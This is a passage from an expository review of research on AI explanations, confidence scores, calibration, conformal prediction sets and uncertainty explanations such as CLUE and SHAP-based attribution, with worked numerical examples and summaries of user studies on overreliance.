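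People also relied less on wrong suggestions when the researchers paid them 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent. In another study, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

In one version of the task, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people took part in this version, and a real system that could detect its own illegal moves would presumably avoid them.

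Mazes are an unusually favorable case, since anyone can recognize a wall and every error was visible. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found almost the opposite pattern with feature-based explanations. Among their 200 participants, explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions, but the effect vanished as decisions became harder, and on the hardest ones explanations may even have increased overreliance. The two results are compatible because people can check a path without knowing the right exit, but they need a good idea of the answer already to judge whether a model has weighed the features properly. Explanations are therefore more useful on difficult tasks only if checking remains easy.

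Feature attributions can still expose a serious flaw, such as a lung cancer model highlighting something outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely improves decisions. First, a model can give a wrong answer for reasons that look credible, like the praise in the film review. Second, it can reach a correct answer for bad reasons. A user who notices the flaw may then reject the answer, and even one who suspends judgment has to solve the problem from scratch.

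### Explanations as a sign of competence

An explanation can also influence people who don't check it. If they see an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, they will follow its advice more often, whether that advice is right or wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. All participants saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time on these tasks. Three groups also saw a written explanation, which the researchers asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

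The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, but they did affect how often people followed the AI. Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above the level for predictions alone, so ordinary, fluent reasons may be enough to increase it. The researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness, but the extremely persuasive explanations seem to have put some people off.

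Greater reliance on the AI did not improve accuracy, even though the AI was fairly accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that this was because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation. The share of participants who outperformed the AI was 30% with predictions alone, 31% with neutral explanations, and 23% to 24% with the two persuasive kinds, but these differences were not statistically significant.

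*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examines which beliefs might lead people to follow bad advice. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and gave about half of them SHAP explanations of the AI's advice. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that only half of the advice in the experiment was correct. They counted a consultation as harmful when someone abandoned a correct first judgment for the AI's wrong one, and as helpful when the AI's advice corrected a wrong first judgment. On average, each participant had 1.0 harmful and 0.6 helpful consultations.

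People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. In the researchers' statistical model, greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful consultations (a coefficient of −0.255), as one would expect if people understood the AI better. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful consultations (0.428 combined). The overall association was therefore positive, at 0.173. It was almost the same for helpful consultations (0.174), which is consistent with people following right and wrong advice alike.

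This is weaker evidence that explanations cause harm than the coefficients make it appear. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so following the AI more often may have led people to rate it more highly. The correlation between receiving explanations and the number of harmful consultations was only 0.105, below the threshold of about 0.14 for statistical significance with 200 people. The study offers a plausible account of how explanations could mislead people, but does not establish that they did.

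### Explanations and confidence in one's own ability

Explanations can also change how people judge their own chance of being right, as von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing (Not) to Know*. They asked 149 German real estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments. For each apartment, the agents could predict the price themselves or delegate to an AI, whose prediction they could not see. Beforehand, some agents saw SHAP plots of how the AI generally used features such as living space.

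Agents without explanations expected to get 54.2% of prices right to within 10%, but got 10.8% right. With explanations, they expected to get 43.7% right and got 14.4%, which was not a significant improvement in accuracy. Their average overconfidence therefore fell from 43 points to 29. They also delegated 54% of cases to the AI instead of 41%, and the average error of the resulting predictions fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. The AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000, so much of the gain could have come simply from delegating more cases to it.

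A second experiment provides a better test of whether explanations help people tell cases apart. The analysis covered 152 finance and insurance workers, who predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. Explanations lowered people's confidence from 67.5% to 61.0% on loans they usually got wrong, and from 69.8% to 66.2% on loans they usually got right. The gap in confidence between the two groups of loans grew from 2.3 points to 5.2. This improvement is small, given that people without AI had correctly predicted 46% of the first group and 81% of the second. Explanations also made people more underconfident on the loans they usually got right.

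Confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's approach differed from their own. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that the contrast leads people to notice something they had overlooked. Participants could not see individual answers, so this benefit does not depend on checking them. It therefore does not show that the same explanations would help anyone spot a wrong answer.

### Faithfulness

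An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to the reader. Some models are simple enough for people to follow their workings directly. For more complex models, methods such as SHAP provide approximate explanations. A language model's rationale is itself generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

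Suppose the vehicle classifier relied on camouflage, but its explanation highlighted the vehicle's turret and tracks. The analyst would then have good reason to accept the label, whereas a faithful explanation would have led them to doubt it. This can happen even if nobody has tampered with the system.

Faithful explanations can give users good reason to trust some answers more than others. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its faithful explanations look sound for 72 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Answers with sound-looking explanations are then right 72 times out of 77, or 94% of the time, while the others are right 8 times out of 23, or 35%.

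Now suppose the system produces explanations that look sound 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. An answer with a sound-looking explanation is right 72 times out of 90, and an answer without one is right 8 times out of 10. Both figures are 80%, the AI's overall accuracy, so the explanations no longer help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who still believes the explanations are faithful will be 94% confident in answers that are right only 80% of the time.

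The experiment by Marusich and colleagues shows how easily an explanation's plausibility can change when the evidence does not. The force of the model's argument depended on the prompt, but the model made the same prediction under all three prompts in 111 of the 116 cases the researchers tried. Each prompt asked for the prediction before the explanation, so the written reasons cannot have been steps toward the prediction, though they may still describe its basis correctly.

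Faithfulness matters less when the user can verify the answer directly. Fok and Weld point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification does not describe how they found the answer, but it may still show that the answer is right. Conversely, the full list of weights in a large linear model is faithful but of little use for checking a single prediction. Fok and Weld also cite two studies in which people made no significantly better decisions with inherently interpretable models than with approximate explanations. They accept that faithful explanations may help users learn over time what an AI can do. An analyst who wants to predict where a classifier is likely to fail next needs to know what it actually relies on.

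A bad explanation can harm people even when the answer is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), people who saw incorrect explanations alongside correct AI advice picked up flawed ways of reasoning. They performed worse with the AI, and afterwards they had a poorer grasp of how to do the task themselves. Measures such as RAIR would not capture this later harm, because they assess only whether people follow correct advice at the time.

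## How confidence is measured, corrected and shown

With only an explanation, users have to judge for themselves how likely an output is to be right. A confidence score gives them an estimate, but this helps only if the estimate is accurate and they respond to it sensibly.

### Where the number comes from

Most classifiers compute a probability for every possible label and use the highest one as the confidence score. A neural network first gives each label *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

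*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Logistic regression produces probabilities directly, while a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, can use the share of trees that vote for a label as that label's probability (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Predictions*).

Class probabilities mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty. If half of the training images with the same silhouette showed trucks and half showed tanks, a well-trained network will give each label about 50%. Class probabilities are a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty because they add up to 1 even for an image unlike anything in the training set, and one label may get nearly all of the total.

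One approach is to train several networks separately, then use their average probability as the confidence score and their disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the average probability of "truck" is 50% for each of two images. Every network gives 50% for the first image, while for the second, half give 100% and half give 0%. The averaged prediction has an entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, of 1 bit in both cases. The average entropy of the networks' own predictions is 1 bit for the first image and 0 for the second. The difference between these two entropies is the uncertainty due to disagreement, which is 0 bits for the first image and 1 bit for the second. The first image's uncertainty therefore counts as aleatoric and the second's as epistemic. Monte Carlo dropout, which requires less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.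 Neither method detects a mistake that all the networks or runs share.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so its confidence can be measured by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. If eight out of ten agree, the confidence score is 80%. This score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, since answers may vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the knowledge. A misconception that the model repeats every time scores 100%.

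A developer can also ask a language model to state its own confidence. The model generates this statement as text, like the rest of its answer, so the stated confidence may not match how often the model is right. It also does not reliably separate one kind of uncertainty from the other.

Finally, a second model can learn to predict the first one's mistakes. Behzad and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people earned more than $80,000, and it was right 80% of the time. They then trained a decision tree to separate the cases the forest got right from those it got wrong. Each branch of the tree ends in a group of similar people, and the forest's accuracy within that group serves as the confidence score. This score can pick up weaknesses of either kind, but only if they caused errors in the data used to train the tree. The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the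 forest had made a mistake.

### Measuring and correcting miscalibration

The most common measure of confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort a model's outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

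Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of outputs in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of outputs, acc is the share of outputs in the bin that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. The table shows an invented model that answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 11 points | 5.5 |
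| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. All of it comes from overconfidence, since the model's average confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 71%.

A low ECE can hide large errors, because overconfidence about some cases and underconfidence about others cancel out when both fall in the same bin. The measure also depends on where researchers set the bin boundaries.

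Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularized, is a simple way to correct a network that is generally overconfident or underconfident. It divides every raw score by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Dividing a network's raw scores by a temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and so lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labeled cases not used in training. Dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the scores, so the most probable label, and therefore the network's accuracy, stays the same.

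For the model in the table, the best-fitting temperature is about 1.85. It changes the three confidence levels from 95%, 75% and 55% to about 83%, 64% and 53%, and the ECE falls from 10 points to about 2. The model still gets 71 answers right. The lowest level was accurate before and is now slightly too low, because a single temperature cannot correct one group of answers without affecting the others. Adjusting the temperature also doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones within a group.

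### Prediction sets and what they guarantee

A system can also express uncertainty by giving several possible labels instead of one. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (June 2026) applied this to cancer subtypes. For one breast cancer patient, the system gave three labels that differed in the status of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. Unlike a confidence score of 50%, this set would show a clinician that HER2 status was uncertain, so they could order a test for it.

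Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the right label with a chosen frequency. Suppose the developer of the vehicle classifier chooses 90%. The developer takes 99 labeled images that were not used in training and gives each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.8, as the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score would be at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 20%. If the network gives 55% to "truck", 30% to "tank" and 15% to "carrier", the set is {truck, tank}. If it gives 97% to "truck", the set is {truck}.

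The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score for the correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. In general, for *n* calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the calibration score in place ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The probability that the set contains the correct label, known as its coverage, is at least 1 − α.

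Conformal prediction does not require accurate probabilities. In tests on retinal disease screening, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that it brought coverage close to the target even for a model whose uncorrected sets had almost never contained the right answer. Poor probabilities do make the sets larger, however. In the cancer study, the set still contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases where the single best prediction was wrong, but a system that always listed every subtype would score 100%.

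The coverage guarantee is an average over cases. Imagine 1,000 images, 900 easy and 100 hard. If the sets contain the right label for 97% of the easy images (873) and 27% of the hard ones (27), coverage is exactly 90%. An analyst looking at a hard image would be wrong to think that its set had a 90% chance of containing the right label. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), an introduction to the method, invites this mistake when it explains a 95% set {B, D} as meaning that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". The method guarantees only that 95% of the sets it produces across all patients contain the right disease.

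The conformal prediction guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets a developer might collect. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may rely on too few calibration cases because the usual guarantee holds for any number. With nine cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. A threshold chosen this way has about a 13% chance of giving a true coverage below 80%. With 99 cases, the chance is about 0.3%.

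Finally, the counting argument fails if new cases come from a different source. For example, the guarantee would no longer hold if a new camouflage pattern appeared, which is when the analyst would need it most.

### Do prediction sets help people decide?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favor, from a preregistered experiment with 450 people. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list for coverage, so that they differed only in size. The conformal sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and their size varied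 with the model's uncertainty.

People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three labels on all three tasks (59.1% compared with 55.4% on the emotion task). They gained most when the set contained a single label, which suggests that much of the benefit came from knowing when the model had no serious alternative. But on two of the tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time.

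*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favorable result, with 600 people and a much longer list of possible labels. Participants saw no predictions, the top prediction, the top ten or a conformal set. On ordinary images, people with conformal sets were less accurate than people with the top predictions. On images the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost, conformal sets improved accuracy.

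The lists that the conformal sets were compared with probably explain much of the difference. In the first experiment, the three labels came without probabilities, so only the conformal sets gave information about uncertainty. In the second, the top predictions came with probabilities, which were well calibrated for ordinary images but not for distorted ones. So conformal sets seem most useful when good probabilities are unavailable. The size of the sets may also have been a burden in the second experiment. More than half of the ordinary images the researchers drew on had sets of at most one label, but about 5% had sets of more than 100.

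Users' opinions are a weak substitute for such tests. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses rated plots of conformal intervals as clearer and more useful than plots of simpler intervals, but the survey did not measure their decisions. Participants in the image-labeling experiment were willing to pay about the same for every display, though some displays helped them more than others.

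### Calibrated and miscalibrated scores in use

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of calibration in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* by keeping an AI's accuracy at 70% and changing only its confidence. Their 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI's average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when it was calibrated, but by only 6.5 points when it was underconfident and 7.2 when it was overconfident. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem.

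In a second experiment with 126 new participants, the researchers disclosed the miscalibration and gave feedback during an initial phase. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem, but their results did not improve significantly because they also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more correct advice.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a larger contrast between calibrated and miscalibrated confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then could revise their answer after seeing advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of the puzzles. The AI expressed high, medium or low confidence in words rather than as percentages, because people disagree about whether a figure such as 75% is high. Participants' accuracy rose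 by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was calibrated and by 2 points where it was miscalibrated.

Overconfidence and underconfidence in the AI were both harmful. One index compares how often people abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice with how often they kept their answer. It was 0.14 when the AI gave wrong advice with low confidence and 0.46 when it did so with high confidence. A similar index compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they accepted the advice. It was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident and 5.96 when its confidence was low, so people mostly rejected correct advice given with low confidence.

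The size of these effects depends heavily on an unusual definition of calibration. Fregosi and colleagues call confidence calibrated when the AI is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated in the opposite cases. By the usual definition, a calibrated AI is wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. In this experiment, the confidence label was always a correct guide to whether the AI was right on the "calibrated" puzzles and always misleading on the "miscalibrated" ones. The results therefore show how strongly people respond to confidence, but not how much a developer would gain by lowering a model's ECE. The two groups also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the difference may be due to difficulty.

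People can learn to correct distorted confidence scores if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (*Learning to Trust*, 2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was correct, and told them the truth after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Participants whose AI's confidence was not shifted up or down finished at about the same level. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant a probable error, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

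The task was favorable to learning because feedback was immediate and an ideal observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. A doctor who learns months later, if at all, whether a diagnosis was correct gets much less useful feedback. But the result shows that scores can be consistently too high and still contain the information a user needs, as long as higher scores go with better answers.

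### Overall accuracy or accuracy on similar cases

Many systems come with a single accuracy figure, which cannot show users what outputs to reject. Behzad and colleagues compared this figure with two others that vary from case to case. They asked 272 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $80,000, using a table of facts about each person. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 cases, and participants learned after each decision whether they were right.

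| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the groups shown a confidence score or the accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than the group without AI. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, which weakens this comparison.

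The researchers had also chosen the AI's errors so that half came with a suitably low score and half with a misleadingly high one. When the score was low, the odds of following the wrong prediction were 39% lower for people who saw confidence scores, and 45% lower for people who saw accuracy on similar cases, than for people who saw only the prediction. When the score was misleadingly high, the odds were 2.8 times as high with confidence scores and 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar cases. The differences between the two displays were not significant.

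*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) apparently draws on the same study to advise designers of clinical systems. It recommends showing accuracy on similar past cases, which it calls "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The figures above give that claim little support. In those cases, people who saw the accuracy on similar cases followed wrong predictions more often than people who saw no score. They did so somewhat less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference could be due to chance. Clinicians may also respond differently from members of the public guessing incomes. The figures better support the conclusion that a case-specific figure helps more than a general one, and that it misleads people when it is wrong.

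### Numbers, words and colors

The same score can lead to different decisions depending on its format. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared scores shown as decimal numbers with scores shown as traffic lights. Its 104 participants matched customers' emails to one of eight prepared replies that an AI had ranked by fit. Neither format was better overall, but the two groups differed significantly on three of the ten emails. Two of these show how each format can mislead.

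On one email, the AI's first choice had a score of 0.50 and its second choice, the correct one, had 0.24. The traffic lights showed these scores as yellow and red. Of the people who saw numbers, 96% chose correctly, compared with 84% of those who saw traffic lights, perhaps because red looked like a warning to reject the second choice. On another email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and the second choice was again correct. Both lights were yellow, and 88% of the people who saw them chose correctly, compared with 66% of those who saw numbers. The numbers may have made the first choice look like the clear favorite, while the two yellow lights may have prompted people to decide for themselves.

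These explanations are guesses after the fact, and a few significant differences among ten emails are weak evidence. Still, they suggest that colors can exaggerate or hide a difference between two options, depending on where the designer sets the boundaries between colors. People with traffic lights also reported a slightly higher workload, though the difference was not significant.

### When inflated confidence improves decisions

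If people misread accurate confidence scores, inaccurate ones might lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing US cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. They first collected thousands of decisions in which people gave an answer on a sliding scale, saw advice, and could then adjust their answer. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI. People changed their answer only about half the time.

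From these data the researchers built a model of human behavior in two stages. The first predicts whether a person will respond to the advice, and the second predicts how far they will move. They then searched for the distortion of the confidence scores that would lead to the best final answers according to this model. If *A* is the log-odds of the advice, with its sign showing which answer the AI favors, the new confidence is

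*g*(*A*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(*A*)(α|*A*| + β)))

The number α works like the inverse of a temperature, and β adds a fixed boost. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% confidence becomes 80%, and no advice appears with less than 73% confidence. As with temperature scaling, the recommended answer never changes.

The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to see either the original or the inflated scores. The inflated scores improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a further test with British participants, the gain was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British data.

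This is good evidence that calibrated numbers do not always produce the most accurate decisions. But the advice was much more accurate than the participants, at 90% on paintings compared with their 64%. People in that position gain by following the advice more often, even if they are no better at spotting its errors. In Guo and colleagues' framework, inflated confidence can reduce reliance loss without reducing discrimination loss. Inflated confidence may well do harm when the AI is less accurate, which would explain why Li and colleagues found that overconfidence reduced the benefit of advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, in a task that also used photographs of cities.

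The method therefore depends on an accurate model of how its users misread confidence. A boost designed for people who ignore good advice would lead a doctor who already accepts too much advice to accept even more. Users may also adapt to the boost. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials, and people who did the same here would cancel out the boost. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and did not study experts or long-term use. They write that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

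They also concede that the altered scores can mislead users. Someone who sees 80% will reasonably believe that such answers are right four times out of five. A doctor might use that figure to decide whether to order another test, or repeat it to a patient, and the designers' model of how people revise their answers covers neither use. Fregosi and colleagues add that in high-stakes work, distorted confidence scores may worsen the biases they are supposed to correct.

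Designers can adapt confidence scores to users without making the scores false. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose human-aligned calibration, which takes the user's own confidence into account but keeps the AI's scores calibrated. A system could also show the true score and add that the AI is usually more accurate than people at this task, though this may influence users less. In the study by Behzad and colleagues, stating the AI's overall accuracy made people somewhat more likely to follow it but barely changed how often they were right.

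## Explaining uncertainty and attaching uncertainty to explanations

The simplest way to combine an explanation with a confidence score is to show them side by side. In the vehicle example, the analyst would see that a label depends on the camouflage pattern and that the classifier is 60% confident in it. The analyst would still have to guess where the uncertainty comes from and whether the explanation is reliable.

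Designers can combine explanation and uncertainty more closely. They can explain the uncertainty itself, for instance by reporting that the classifier has low confidence because the camouflage is unusual. They can also state how reliable the explanation is, for instance by reporting that camouflage raised the probability of "truck" by 20 percentage points, give or take 8. These uncertainties are separate, because a classifier may have high confidence in a label even when a program's explanation of that label is unreliable.

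*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a system explain its prediction when the model is confident and explain the uncertainty when it is not. The paper argues that an uncertain prediction may depend heavily on chance features of training, such as the network's random starting weights, and that an explanation of it would reflect them too. However, users then don't get the reasons for the label in the cases where they most need to judge it for themselves.

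### Finding a change that would make the model certain

Antorán and colleagues' method, counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations (CLUE), searches for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model's prediction certain. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits gives an uncertain prediction for a seven with a dash across its stem, because the training data contained few such sevens. CLUE might return the same seven without the dash, and comparing the two images would show the user that the dash caused the uncertainty.

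CLUE reduces the classifier's uncertainty by changing a code, a short list of numbers that represents the input, rather than the pixels. Adjusting the pixels directly tends to add meaningless noise that happens to make the classifier confident. CLUE avoids this by using a second network, a variational autoencoder, which learns what realistic inputs look like. Its encoder compresses an input into a code, and its decoder turns a code back into an input that resembles the training data.

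For an original input *x*₀, the algorithm looks for the code *z* that minimizes

*L*(*z*) = *H*(*x*) + λ|*x* − *x*₀|

Here *x* is the input decoded from *z*, *H*(*x*) is the model's uncertainty about it, and |*x* − *x*₀| is the total change across all features. The number λ determines how heavily changes count against a candidate. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Encode *x*₀ to get a starting code *z*.
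2. Decode *z* into an input *x*.
3. Run the model on *x* to get its uncertainty, and add the penalty for the change to get *L*.
4. Work out how *L* would respond to a small change in each number in *z*, and adjust *z* to lower it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until *L* stops falling noticeably, for at most 35 rounds.
6. Decode the final code and highlight where the result differs from *x*₀.

In an invented example, the model's uncertainty about the dashed seven is 0.9 and λ is 0.03. Leaving the image unchanged gives *L* = 0.9. Removing the dash changes the image by 10 units and lowers the uncertainty to 0.2, so *L* = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Redrawing the whole digit neatly lowers the uncertainty to 0.05 but changes the image by 30 units, so *L* = 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. Removing the dash is the best of the three because it gives the lowest *L*.

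The result depends on the quality of the autoencoder. A weak one may fail to reproduce the dash, which removes the uncertainty before the search begins. The highlighted differences then show what the autoencoder failed to reproduce, which may have little to do with the classifier's uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues found this problem with small autoencoders. Their method also requires a model whose uncertainty changes smoothly with the input, so it suits neural networks but not random forests.

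Several small changes may each make the model certain, and a user who sees only one may overlook the others. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore produces a varied set of changes within a fixed distance of the original. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a method that summarizes such changes for people auditing a model.

These changes are not recommendations for action. If a medical model would be certain about a patient with lower blood pressure, that does not mean lowering the patient's blood pressure would help. The model can also be certain and wrong. The altered input may get a different label from the original unless the developer penalizes label changes.

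### Dividing uncertainty among the features

Feature attribution can also explain uncertainty. The SHAP calculation works for any number a model produces, so a developer can replace the prediction with a measure of uncertainty. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) lists versions that divide up entropy, variance or the size of the model's errors. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the width of conformal prediction intervals, which are ranges of values with the same kind of guarantee as prediction sets.

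Suppose a model predicts the price of a used car with an interval that is $6,000 wide on average. For a car with very high mileage, the average width is $10,000 given only the mileage, $5,000 given only the year of manufacture, and $8,000 given both. Mileage widens the interval by $4,000 if it is added first and by $3,000 if it is added second, so its share is the average, $3,500. The year narrows the interval by $1,000 if it is added first and by $2,000 if it is added second, so its share is −$1,500. The shares add up to $2,000, which is how much wider this car's interval is than average.

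High mileage may also be the model's main reason for predicting a low price. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the predicted price of a very large house is uncertain because of its size, although size is still an important predictor. An explanation of the uncertainty therefore cannot replace an explanation of the prediction, and users could easily confuse two bar charts that rank the same features.

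Developers who use several networks to estimate uncertainty can also explain each network's prediction separately and then calculate how much each feature's contribution varies between networks. Bley and colleagues proposed this method, and Schiller and colleagues evaluated it. Suppose one network adds 30 points to its prediction for mileage and 10 for year, while another adds 10 for each. Their predictions differ by 20 points, entirely because of mileage. The variance of the mileage contribution is 100 and that of the year contribution is 0, so the method correctly attributes the uncertainty to mileage.

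But the method can also find uncertainty in the explanation when the networks make the same prediction. If the second network instead added 10 points for mileage and 30 for year, both networks would add 40 points. The prediction would not vary, yet each feature's contribution would have a variance of 100. A chart that shows each feature's variance separately would not show that these differences cancel out in the prediction.

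Schiller and colleagues tested the method on a wine-quality dataset with 11 features by giving one feature at a time an extreme value, which should have moved that feature up the ranking of sources of uncertainty. Its rank improved by about 70% on average, as in a move from tenth place to third, with explanation methods based on the network's internal calculations, but fell with versions of SHAP and LIME that rely on random sampling. The researchers had expected these versions to do poorly because sampling adds variation unrelated to the model's uncertainty. The result does not apply to SHAP calculations that divide up the uncertainty directly, like the one for the car.

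On images of handwritten digits, the altered areas moved down in the ranking with every method tested. Schiller and colleagues could not tell whether the explanations or the test itself was at fault. Their evaluation was purely technical, and they leave the question of whether the explanations are useful to people to future studies.

### Why explanations vary

Random sampling is one reason the same prediction can get different explanations. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many altered versions of a case, for example by hiding parts of an image, and runs the model on each. It fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and reports the formula's coefficients as the importance of each feature. Another run uses different altered versions and may rank the features differently. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020),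 in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, found that for one case in a dataset on re-arrest, LIME's results with 100 altered versions contradicted those with 2,000.

Explanations can also change substantially after a tiny change to the case. Two loan applicants with almost the same income and debts might get the same decision but different explanations, which would make it hard for a loan officer to learn anything general from either one.

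Finally, several models may fit the data equally well but use the features differently, like the two networks that computed the same total in different ways. A developer who retrains a model may therefore get the same predictions with different explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) suggests that an explanation should reflect this uncertainty from training, perhaps by giving a range of values for each feature, but describes how best to do so as an open question.

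### Intervals on feature importances

Slack and colleagues developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and SHAP that give an interval for each feature's importance. BayesLIME fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME, but treats the coefficients as unknown quantities and each altered version of the input as evidence about them. Its best estimates are the same as LIME's. The intervals are wide if there are few altered versions or if the formula fits the model's outputs poorly.

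If all altered versions count equally, the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

1.96 × 2*s* / √*N*

where *N* is the number of altered versions and *s* is the typical gap between the formula and the model's output. Suppose *s* is 0.2 in the vehicle example. With 100 altered images, the margin is 0.08, and the results might be as follows.

| Altered images | Importance of camouflage | Importance of turret |
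|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| 1,600 | 0.15 (0.13 to 0.17) | 0.20 (0.18 to 0.22) |

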